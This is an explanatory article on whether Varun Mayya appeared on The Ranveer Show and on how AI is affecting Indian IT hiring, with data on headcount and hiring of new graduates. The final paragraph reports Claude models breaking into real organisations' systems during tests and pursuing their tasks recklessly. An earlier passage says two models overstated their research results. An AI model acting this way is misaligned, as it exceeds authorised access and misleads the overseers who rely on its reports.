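# Varun Mayya on The Ranveer Show: AI, jobs and India's future

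## The Ranveer Show, Varun Mayya and India's IT industry

Varun Mayya is an Indian technology entrepreneur, author and YouTuber. He has been a guest on The Ranveer Show, a podcast of long interviews hosted by Ranveer Allahbadia, a YouTuber and businessman from Mumbai, to talk about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to work in India. His argument is mostly about white-collar work, which is office work such as coding, accounting, design or customer support.

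India has a particular stake in how AI affects jobs because more than five million people there work in IT services, the industry that writes, tests and maintains software and runs back-office work for mostly foreign clients. For a generation, the industry has been the standard route from an engineering college into the middle class.

### The show

Allahbadia began on YouTube in 2015 with fitness and self-improvement videos under the name BeerBiceps, and later moved into interviews. The show runs in English on the BeerBiceps channel and in Hindi on a sister channel. When hackers took over the channels in September 2024, Indian news outlets reported that Allahbadia had about 12 million subscribers across seven channels. That total counts people more than once if they subscribe to several channels, and it doesn't show how many people watched a given episode.

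Episodes are long and frequent. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Ranveer Show* lists episode 329 on 8 August 2023 and episode 438 on 27 August 2024, about two a week. A conversation with the comedian Akaash Singh about the Ambani family's wedding ran for 52 minutes, and one on astrology ran for almost two and a half hours. Guests in August 2023 included a teacher of tantric practice, a neurosurgeon, the film actor Dulquer Salmaan and Sri Lanka's high commissioner to India. Allahbadia has also interviewed the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and Arnold Schwarzenegger. No host could be an expert in all these subjects, so an episode's accuracy depends heavily on the guest.

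Allahbadia had discussed AI with government guests since at least June 2023, when he interviewed Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and information technology, in episode 316. In August 2024, S. Somanath, then chairman of the Indian space agency ISRO, spent about nine minutes of a 104-minute episode on AI and robotics, according to the chapter times that My Podcast Data reproduces. An August 2023 interview with the political commentator Tehseen Poonawalla also has an eleven-minute chapter on how to create employment in India.

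The show paused for two months in 2025 after Allahbadia asked a contestant on the comedy programme *India's Got Latent* a sexual question, which caused a national row. It returned with a Buddhist monk as the guest, according to IBTimes India's *Ranveer Allahbadia drops first podcast on TRS with monk*.

### Varun Mayya

Much of Mayya's work concerns how Indians find jobs or earn money online. Khan (2021), in *'Pyjama Profit' author Varun Mayya talks about JobSpire, Avalon Voices and more*, introduced him as the founder of JobSpire, a recruitment platform in Bengaluru, and the man behind Avalon Meta, an education start-up. *Pyjama Profit*, which he wrote with Abhinav Arora, is a guide to freelancing.

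Avalon Meta became Scenes, which made software for online creators to run paid communities. Inc42's *Unacademy’s Graphy Acquires Scenes To Strengthen Creator Offerings* (2023) lists the founders as Mayya, Arora and Shashank Udupa and the founding year as 2019, though other reports give 2021. In June 2023, Graphy, a creator-software business owned by the education company Unacademy, bought Scenes for an undisclosed sum. Mayya was chief executive at the time. *Varun Mayya*, his profile on the software-launch site Product Hunt, still gives that title, which is out of date. It also lists several smaller ventures, including Enkidu, pitched as a way to start and run a company at zero cost.

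Mayya's main business now is Aeos, which he co-founded with his wife, Achina Mayya. Their publisher, Penguin, calls it "a content and AI company" on its author page, *Varun Mayya*, and credits the couple's Instagram and YouTube channels with more than 100 million views a month. The two also wrote *The Content Creator Handbook*. In *Our 2024*, a post in the newsletter Truthseeker Musings, Mayya wrote that Aeos had more than 300 full-time employees, was profitable and had grown without outside investors. Most of its revenue comes from other businesses. He added that making videos, which people assume takes up his time, "has been mostly automated for a long time."

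Outlook Respawn's *Aeos Games on Unleash the Avatar and India's Gaming Future* (2026) also names Varun and his brother Rohan Mayya as co-founders of a games studio, with Rohan as chief executive. About 30 core staff are making an action game set in a mythological India. The family is funding the work with its own money, and Rohan Mayya says the studio uses no generative AI. The studio advertises the game as handmade, while another of Varun Mayya's companies sells AI-assisted content.

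On 17 February 2026 Mayya moderated a public talk at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru between its director, Govindan Rangarajan, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), Mayya asked about drug discovery, scientific taste and research funding. He also asked how long he had left to release his game, having tried Genie, a DeepMind model that turns a typed description into a playable world. Hassabis answered that Genie's worlds lasted only a minute and did not yet make a fun game, and that good games would still need designers.

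The event is evidence of Mayya's standing as an interviewer and populariser of AI, but neither it nor his career suggests research expertise. He knows hiring, freelancing and online media production first-hand, so he is a better source on those subjects than on the future of AI in general.

### Generative AI and AGI

Generative AI produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Developers train a model on a very large body of existing material, and the model uses the statistical patterns it learns to make something new. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. Most discussions of AI and Indian jobs are about generative AI, because much office work consists of producing text or code to order.

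Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The term is imprecise. Mayya joked to the audience at IISc that new models had felt like AGI to him until he moved the goalposts, so his username on Twitter (now X) is "waiting for AGI".

He then asked Hassabis which capability would settle the matter. Hassabis said he had always defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He uses the human brain as the benchmark because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. By that standard, the systems of February 2026 fell short on creativity, continuous learning and long-term planning. They were also uneven, able to win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad but still get a fairly simple problem wrong. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew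 in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He thought a system that could pass was still a few years away.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without being able to reinvent physics, so two people who both predict AGI in five years may mean quite different things.

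The distinction matters less for employment than it might seem. Rangarajan told the same audience that AI was already a good enough tool to use and that "we need not worry about AGI". He was encouraging scientists to speed up their research, but the point also applies to jobs. A program that does half of a software tester's work changes the economics of software testing, whether or not it is AGI.

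### What the two men sell

Both men have a financial interest in what young Indians decide to learn.

Allahbadia's commercial interest is the more direct. Most of the episode descriptions that My Podcast Data collects open with a link to his own app, Level SuperMind, which he billed as a meditation app in 2023 and a "mind performance" app in 2024. The 2024 descriptions also advertise a podcasting course from his training company, BeerBiceps SkillHouse. The sales page for another of the company's courses, *Video Editing*, offers more than 14 hours of recorded lessons for ₹5,899 and a version limited to 30 students for ₹29,999. The stated mission is to turn a passion into a "money making career". Allahbadia also co-founded Monk Entertainment, an agency that manages online creators. He was recommending work he sells training for when he argued in August 2026 that many content creators can build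 sustainable careers while few film actors earn real money, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Ranveer Allahbadia says content creation pays better than film industry* (2026).

Mayya's interests are more spread out. Aeos earns most of its money from companies, so his income depends less on anxious students than on businesses believing that AI is changing media and marketing quickly and that they need help to keep up.

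He also has links to the training business. Faisal writes in *YouTube channel tips* that Varun and Achina Mayya co-founded Aevy TV, a YouTube channel of explainer videos that drew nearly 10 million views in its first five months. Aevy now sells courses. The sales page for its *Highly Rated Gen AI Editing Masterclass* addresses job-seekers and calls video editing "the right niche" for anyone trying to enter a growing industry. Aevy says it has trained more than 5,000 students over 14 rounds of its video course, and it lists Mayya among the creators its graduates have since worked with. It is unclear whether the Mayyas still own any of Aevy. The sign-up form *Our Second Cohort is Full. Join our Waitlist* lists Mayya as one of the mentors on a separate five-month programme for would-be creators.

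Mayya's business interests don't make his forecasts wrong. Someone who employs 300 people in digital media has good reason to watch what AI does to that work, and may see it earlier than an economist would. But they do call for extra care with the claim that office jobs are in danger and that making content is the way out. Aevy's sales pitch says generative AI is "democratizing" the tools for making content, but a skill that becomes easier to acquire attracts more competitors. Aevy answers that storytelling and motion design will still give a trained editor an edge. That may well be true, but Aevy has a commercial interest in saying so.

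### How IT services firms earn money

Large Indian IT firms such as Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by selling their employees' time. Suppose a bank in London needs engineers to maintain its payments software. An Indian firm can supply them for much less than the bank would pay at home, and its profit is the difference between what it charges for an engineer's time and what the engineer costs to employ.

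In a "time and materials" contract, the client pays a rate for every hour or month worked. In a fixed-price contract, the client pays a set sum for a finished result. Firms usually set that sum by estimating the hours, so it also depends on labour time.

The model depends on a steady supply of freshers, the Indian term for new graduates in their first job. The big firms have recruited them from engineering colleges by the thousand, trained them for a few months and put them on simple work such as testing, fixing small bugs and answering routine support requests. A much smaller number of experienced staff supervise them. People in the industry call this structure the pyramid. Its wide base of low-paid juniors keeps the average hourly cost down, and each year's intake replaces those who leave or move up. For decades, firms that wanted much more revenue hired many more people.

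In an example with invented numbers, a firm has ten people testing software for one client. Together they work 1,000 hours a month. The client pays $20 an hour, and the firm pays $12 an hour in wages. An AI tool that costs $1,000 a month then lets the team do the same testing in 500 hours.

| Situation (invented figures, per month) | Hours worked | Client pays | Wages | Tool | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
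| Before the tool | 1,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Hourly billing; five people move to other paid work | 500 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Hourly billing; five people sit idle on full pay | 500 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 |
| Fixed price stays at $20,000; five people move | 500 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| Fixed price falls to $14,000; five people move | 500 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
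| Hourly billing; client orders twice as much testing | 1,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Under hourly billing, doubling its workers' productivity has cut the firm's profit by more than half. If it cannot find other work for the five spare people, it loses money.

A fixed price reverses the result, but probably not for long. The client can learn about AI tools too, and when the contract is up for renewal, a rival will offer to do the job for less. If the price drops to $14,000, the client saves 30% and the firm earns slightly less than it did at the start, with half the staff.

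The last row is the optimists' case. Clients may order more software work if it gets cheaper, as has happened many times with computing. But to keep everyone busy, the volume of work has to grow by 25% if a tool saves a fifth of the hours, double if it saves half, and grow fivefold if it saves four-fifths. Much of the disagreement about Indian IT jobs is over how large the saving will be and how much extra work clients will want at the lower price.

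The example also suggests that the damage would appear first in graduate hiring. Laying off staff is expensive and makes headlines, so a firm can instead adjust to AI for some time by hiring fewer graduates and letting ordinary resignations shrink its workforce. Engineering students in their final year would then find that recruiters had not come.

How far up the pyramid the effect reaches depends on how large a job the tool can handle alone. Researchers measure this with a time horizon. An AI model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. This measure is hard to apply to a business, because clients will rarely accept work that fails half the time, and someone still has to check it.

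The usual advice to workers in this position is to reskill, which means learning new skills because their old ones are losing value. An experienced engineer can do that while earning a salary and can build on years of dealing with clients. A fresher has less to build on, because tools first take over testing and bug-fixing, the work through which beginners used to learn the trade.

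## What was said about AI on the show, and how audiences responded

Searches found no episode page, show notes, transcript or press report of a conversation between Mayya and Allahbadia. Mayya's appearance on The Ranveer Show is therefore unconfirmed, and there is no basis for attributing predictions about jobs, advice to students or remarks about AGI to either man in such a conversation.

An episode may still exist, because the available listings have large gaps. My Podcast Data's entries for August 2023 and for July and August 2024 list other guests, but they skip from episode 426 to 435 and then to 438. The show notes in The Ranveer Show's *Kevin Pietersen X BeerBiceps* (2026) cover eight episodes from 21 March to 5 April 2026, ending with number 487, and Mayya is not in any of them. The show's YouTube channels are the obvious place to look for one.

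### An episode on AI and careers with another guest

One of those eight episodes, number 483, is about AI and work. Published on 27 March 2026, it is an 85-minute interview with Ansh Mehra, whom the producers call India's leading AI educator. Its title, partly in Hindi, is about multiplying your income with AI tools and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The description and chapter headings show which subjects came up, but not what Mehra argued or how Allahbadia responded.

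The chapter on software jobs, "Coding is Dead, Programming is Life", lasts less than three minutes. According to The Ranveer Show's description, high-level programming is outlasting simple coding. People who make this argument usually distinguish writing instructions in a computer language, which AI now does cheaply, from deciding what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. Even if they are right, this offers little reassurance to freshers, who start with the simple work. The higher-level work also may not employ as many people.

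The description also says that human skills such as judgment, taste and pattern finding are becoming more valuable. This is plausible for judgment and taste, because if anyone can produce ten versions of a design in a minute, the scarce skill is knowing which one to use. But one person with good taste can choose designs for many clients, so a skill can become more valuable while fewer people are paid to use it. Pattern finding is an odd inclusion, since generative AI works by learning patterns from data.

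Much of the episode seems to have been practical. Its longest chapter, at more than ten minutes, is a live demonstration of a "High-Paying Job Roadmap", and another nine minutes cover AI start-ups not worth building. Mehra also presented a framework called SHAPE for staying employable and another called ACE for context engineering, which means choosing what background information to give an AI model with a request. The description doesn't expand either acronym. According to the description, tools such as Perplexity and Claude can give students and company founders a competitive edge. That edge would shrink as their rivals adopted the same tools.

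A chapter of about three minutes covers India's prospects in AI. Its heading includes the figure 1 lakh crore, or one trillion (presumably rupees), without indicating whether this is public spending, private investment or a forecast of the market's size. The description mentions Sarvam and BharatGen, two Indian efforts to build AI models at home so that the country depends less on foreign ones.

Among the dangers of AI, the description mentions job displacement, and two chapter headings mention "Intellectual Obesity" and a "Lazy Brain" trap. No heading mentions AGI, cyberattacks, fraud or the loss of human control over AI, though the two men may have discussed any of these under another heading.

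Mehra's episode shows that the programme has treated AI as a subject for career advice, alongside advertising for Allahbadia's own courses. It can't substitute for an episode with Mayya.

### Mayya on other programmes

Mayya has discussed AI and jobs on at least two other podcasts. The available records of these are also promotional descriptions that list the topics but not the answers.

The first is The Neon Show's *Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss*. The description gives no date, but it mentions a discussion of life after an acquisition, so the interview probably took place after Graphy bought Scenes in June 2023. The host had also sold a company and, according to the show's page, started the podcast to learn from founders and investors how to build a larger one. The listed topics include job loss, the future of AI in India, whether the country will ever produce an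 Apple or a Microsoft, how much money a person needs to retire there, and an argument for celebrating capitalism in India. The description doesn't specify which jobs Mayya expected to disappear, or when.

The other interview, on The Inspiring Talk, was more directly about employment. In an undated Chartable description of the episode, *SCARY Future with AI and How to Save our Jobs*, the host calls Mayya "bullish about AI" and warns that the episode might scare listeners. These descriptions are compatible, because an entrepreneur can expect AI to do a great deal of useful work and therefore to threaten the jobs of the people who do that work now.

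The host promised to cover how AI is taking over jobs, which skills will matter and how listeners can join the top 1% in their occupation. That last goal is a weak answer to a threat to a whole industry. Indian IT services employs more than five million people, so only a little over 50,000 can be in the top 1%, however hard everyone trains. The phrase is the host's, and Mayya may have given more widely useful advice in the conversation.

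He has also talked about AI as a production tool, which is closer to his own business. His 86-minute interview on The BarberShop with Shantanu, *How AI and Deepfakes are changing Content Creation for Modern Businesses*, covered AI avatars, deepfakes, personal branding and building long-term intellectual property. An avatar here is a computer-generated presenter, and a deepfake is synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person. The two technologies overlap, since a business owner can license a digital likeness to make more videos and a fraudster can copy the same face without permission. The interview's description presents the technology as a business opportunity.

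These descriptions are undated and leave out Mayya's answers, so they can't show whether Mayya's views on jobs changed. The transcript of the IISc event is a more reliable record of Mayya's own words, but Hassabis made the AGI forecasts in it.

### Audience response

There is no episode to look up, so view counts, comments and reviews are unavailable for a conversation between Mayya and Allahbadia. The audience for the show's other interviews can vary widely. By 18 January 2024, Allahbadia's interview with Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister with whom he had discussed AI, had about 428,000 views, while his interview with the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, had 8.4 million. The BeerBiceps channel had 1.3 billion views across 1,112 videos, or almost 1.2 million per video. Chandrasekhar's total was well below that average, but a single political interview is weak evidence of how interested the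 audience is in AI.

Shah, writing for the website Social Nation, collected YouTube comments on Mayya's interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They give some evidence of how Mayya's own viewers respond to him. One viewer called the interview a "fanboy moment". Another was proud to see Mayya at Google's I/O conference and said people who think he succeeded early don't know about his seven years of hard work. A third congratulated him on a big moment, and a fourth thanked him for asking great questions in so little time.

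The comments are mostly about Mayya's success and the importance of his guest, with little about AI and nothing about employment. They are also a poor guide to what his audience thinks, because commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, and Shah chose a few admiring comments for an article that urged readers to watch the interview.

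## What has happened to Indian IT jobs and to AI since

India's largest IT services firms were hiring again in 2026, but slowly. The five biggest (Tata Consultancy Services, or TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 employees between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They had added 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Together they employ more than a million people, so their workforce grew by less than 2% in those six months.

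TCS did most of the net hiring. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, reports that TCS added a net 13,537 employees over the six months, so the other four firms together added about 2,500. (The headline figure is wrong; TCS added 4,258 in July–September.) Infosys grew by about 4,500 and HCLTech by about 3,200, so Wipro and Tech Mahindra must have lost roughly 5,000 people between them.

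Growth was even slower over a full year. Infosys had only 551 more employees in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). HCLTech reached a record headcount, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026), but it had shrunk in the previous quarter.

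| Employees | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 593,798 | 598,056 | +4,742 (0.8%) |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 328,062 | 332,542 | +551 (0.2%) |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 223,889 | 230,339 | +3,699 (1.6%) |

The starting date makes TCS's headcount trend look better because it follows a fall of 19,755 in three months, from 613,069 in June 2025, as Jaswal reported in *TCS headcount falls by nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* (2025). In September 2026, headcount was still about 15,000 below its June 2025 level.

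The number of people TCS laid off is disputed. Its head of human resources said the company had released about 6,000, mainly in mid-level and senior roles, while a union accused it of playing down the cuts, according to People Matters. The fall of 19,755 in headcount also includes people who resigned and were not replaced, so it is not a count of layoffs, although Business Standard describes it as one.

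These figures begin in mid-2025, so they don't show how far the firms had already cut back from 2022-23 to 2024-25, after the post-pandemic hiring boom.

### Revenue per employee at TCS

If AI lets each employee do more work, revenue per employee should rise, and at TCS it rose 10.3% in a year. In the September quarter of 2025, the firm had revenue of ₹658 billion and ended with 593,314 employees, or about ₹1.11 million per employee. A year later, it had revenue of ₹732 billion and 598,056 employees, or about ₹1.22 million per employee.

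Much of the increase may come from the exchange rate. TCS earns most of its money abroad, so a weaker rupee raises its revenue in rupees even if it does no more work. In the latest quarter, its revenue rose 1.3% in rupees, but EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) puts growth at constant exchange rates at only 0.5%. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that the industry's revenue was growing by 2–4%. If TCS's underlying growth was in that range, its revenue per employee rose by only 1–3%. TCS also used more subcontractors, whose work adds to revenue but not to headcount.

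Profit margins have held up better than growth. TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21%. *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes this partly to AI-led productivity measures. So the firms do not yet seem to have passed all their savings from AI on to clients through lower prices.

### Fresher hiring

The large firms still take on graduates by the thousand.

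| Firm | Freshers hired, April–September 2026 | Plan for 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | about 24,000 | 25,000 |
| Infosys | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| HCLTech | 7,192 | no figure available |
| Wipro | 1,000 | at least 7,500 |

These four firms took on about 40,000 freshers, more than twice the net growth of all five. Hiring exceeded net growth because so many people leave. At TCS, 13.3% of staff, almost 80,000 people, resign in a year, and the firm has to replace them before its headcount can grow. UnearthInsight estimates that the top five added only 12,000 to 13,000 freshers in the half-year, which is hard to reconcile with the firms' own counts.

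In October 2026 the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer new graduates as AI changed the skills they wanted. Experts quoted in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) warned of a later shortage of experienced workers. TCS's plans are consistent with the reported fall in hiring. HRKatha put the company's hiring target for 2025-26 at more than 40,000. If that target was mainly for new graduates, TCS has cut its intake by more than a third. Wipro is a weaker example because it hopes to at least match last year's number.

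Across the industry, one in four entry-level IT jobs disappeared in a year, according to a report by the job site foundit, covered in Prokerala's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). In the same report, the IT industry's share of fresher hiring fell from 32% to 24%, while fresher hiring as a whole fell by 10%. Together, those figures imply that entry-level IT hiring fell by about a third, so "one in four" may describe only the fall in the industry's share. Job-site data may also miss many of the graduates whom large firms recruit directly from colleges.

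Some of the work has moved to other employers. The foundit index for IT occupations rose by 10% over the year, while its index for the IT industry fell by 6%. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies are hiring their own technology staff. So are global capability centres, the offices multinationals run in India to do their own work. A graduate rejected by Infosys may still find a technology job, but probably not through the mass campus recruitment that made IT services a dependable route.

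Jobs outside technology are often worse. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a national labour survey, found that employment grew between 2018 and 2025, but much of the increase was in agricultural self-employment and low-skill work outside farming.

Two Indian founders blame AI for the shortage of openings, but for different reasons. Nithin Kamath, co-founder of the stockbroker Zerodha, said in December 2026 that companies were getting more done with fewer people, and was particularly concerned about new graduates, according to Hindustan Times' *Nithin Kamath flags AI impact on fresher hiring* (2026). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, said in August that AI and data-centre costs had slowed hiring across the IT sector, according to Hindustan Times' *‘We are not creating new jobs’* (2026). In Kamath's account, AI does work that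 people used to do. Vembu's point about costs could hold even if AI did no useful work, because companies can't spend the same money on both computing and salaries.

Rajesh Varrier, chairman of Cognizant's Indian business, takes a more hopeful view in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). A survey by Cognizant and the education company Pearson offers some support. It found that entry-level workers were moving from carrying out tasks to working alongside AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* (2026). The 750 human-resources leaders surveyed estimated that AI performs 37% of entry-level tasks in India and 33% worldwide.

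Those are managers' estimates, and Cognizant and Pearson both have a commercial interest in companies adopting AI and retraining staff. Entry-level jobs can also both change and become scarcer. If AI does 37% of the work of 100 juniors, their employer can keep all 100 and give them new work, or keep only 63.

### AI and the other causes

Weak client demand is the main rival explanation. TCS's revenue fell at constant exchange rates in each of the three quarters from October 2024 to June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. HRKatha cited subdued demand and delayed client spending when TCS's headcount fell. The latest quarter was only a little better, with growth of 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, while Wipro was flat. Demand from banks and other financial firms helped, but analysts warned in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT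 firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that a broader recovery remained elusive. The ratings firm Crisil expects revenue growth and hiring to stay muted into the next financial year, according to Sangeetha's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both automation and over-hiring after the pandemic. A firm with too many juniors would hire fewer for a while even without generative AI.

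The effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of weak demand because AI can cause weak demand. When a client insists on a lower price because of AI, the IT firm reports lower revenue, just as it would if the client had cut its budget for another reason.

The types of job that are disappearing are better evidence of whether AI is responsible, because a general slump should hurt most kinds of work, while AI should hurt routine work most. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that hiring was not making up for layoffs in software maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and the first tiers of technical support. IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3%, but hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) describes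 a similar split among job openings in June. This is roughly the pattern AI would produce, though demand for cloud and security specialists has other causes too.

Sharma described people with five to twelve years of experience as the most affected, so freshers are not the only group at risk. Yet foundit reported that hiring grew only for people with seven to ten years of experience, by 11%. Both can be true if firms are letting experienced testers go while hiring equally experienced people with other skills. Reskilling would then be worthwhile for an individual, but Sharma warned that people losing traditional roles may not have the skills for the new ones.

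*AI and Jobs*, a study by the Delhi economic research institute ICRIER, links the adoption of generative AI with slower hiring, especially at entry level, though total employment in the sector kept growing. Demand rose fastest in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development. That is evidence against simple replacement, because AI can do part of the work in those occupations. Anand, in *AI and Jobs in India*, describes the study as a joint report with OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses, and notes that it found no mass layoffs. The association between AI adoption and slower hiring doesn't establish that one caused the other.

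Vasu thinks hiring still largely follows revenue. Headcount at the three firms in the first table grew by 0.8% in a year, compared with his estimate of 2–4% growth in industry revenue. On those figures, the link between revenue and hiring has weakened only slightly.

AI is also bringing in business. TCS reported annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion, about a tenth of its total if it still earns roughly $7.5 billion a quarter, as it did in 2025. But companies define AI revenue differently, and some of this may be existing work under a new name. The government think tank NITI Aayog suggested in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) that India could have 10 million technology jobs if it acts strategically. The think tank also warned of a high risk of job displacement, gaps in computer science education and a shortage of AI talent.

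### How juniors learn

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, argues that even if firms manage well with fewer juniors today, they may later run short of senior staff.

A job is made up of several tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them before it replaces the whole job. In a basic call-centre job, for example, AI can handle password resets and questions about orders, leaving a person to deal with the calls it can't resolve. If too few of those calls remain to fill a working day, the employer may merge several jobs into one, so a job can disappear even though AI can't do all of it.

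Routine tasks also train the people who do them. A junior programmer who writes simple code and fixes small mistakes gradually learns how systems fail, and later needs that judgment to design one. Each task is worth little on its own, so handing it to AI looks like an easy way to save money, but years later the firm needs experienced people and has trained too few. A rival may have trained some, and hiring them away may be cheaper than training its own. Every firm has that incentive, so the shortage could affect the whole industry.

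Ravindran and colleagues suggest a different first job, in which beginners supervise and correct AI. A call-centre worker might move from answering calls to handling difficult cases, then to checking quality, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. But a beginner would have to spot an AI's mistakes without having done the work themselves. The white paper leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign careers this way or just hire fewer juniors.

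Its evidence on current hiring is weaker than this argument. It cites a report that the top IT firms added only 17 employees, net, in the first nine months of 2025-26, as a sign that entry-level demand has fallen sharply. But that period includes the large fall in headcount at TCS, which said it mainly cut mid-level and senior staff, so the net figure alone can't show what happened to freshers.

The same paper says an Indian call-centre agent costs four to five times as much as a managed AI voice service, but its table lists ₹8–20 a minute for a person and ₹4–9 for AI, which is closer to double. The prices come from industry guides. The research firm Gartner expects AI customer service to become more expensive than many offshore workers by 2030. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but by May 2025 it was recruiting people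 again because quality had suffered.

Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge that they have little Indian data. Their sources do not systematically measure AI's effects on wages, workload, stress, workplace surveillance or promotion, and cannot show how many displaced workers move into the new roles that AI creates. Their examples are illustrative and nearly all from formal employment, and they call their classification of jobs a "structured hypothesis" for others to test.

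### What employers ask of new graduates

Recruiters increasingly want freshers who can check AI's work. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told NDTV that entry-level workers must be able to supervise AI, catch its errors, apply judgment and understand the customer. Vimal Dangri, head of human resources at the IT firm Mastek, expects less repetitive work and more problem-solving and collaboration. According to foundit, employers mostly want graduates to operate, validate and improve AI systems, and need fewer people to build the models.

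People Matters, reporting on the Cognizant–Pearson survey, suggested that new entry-level staff may need "mid-career" skills and noted that workplaces were changing faster than companies could train people. Internships and substantial projects could teach some of the judgment that beginners used to learn from routine work, but students at well-connected colleges will find both easier to get.

Jobs that are explicitly about AI are also still rare, making up 4% of entry-level hiring in foundit's data, up from about 1% a year earlier. Other openings may call for some use of AI, but a student who prepares only for specialist AI roles is competing for a small part of the market.

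### What AI can do now

AI has improved much faster than the job market has changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

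Models do less well when they have to invent something. Epoch AI, a research group, had two of them use thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to look for a better way to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that the models had not seen, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Much of what Indian IT firms sell, such as testing and maintenance, is closer to METR's tasks than to Epoch AI's.

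Predicted dates for AGI have moved closer. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He uses the demanding definition he gave Mayya in Bengaluru, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November report on Digg. Legg's term means a system that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can, so the two forecasts are for different things. Both men work for a company trying to build AGI.

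More capable models have caused new kinds of accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.
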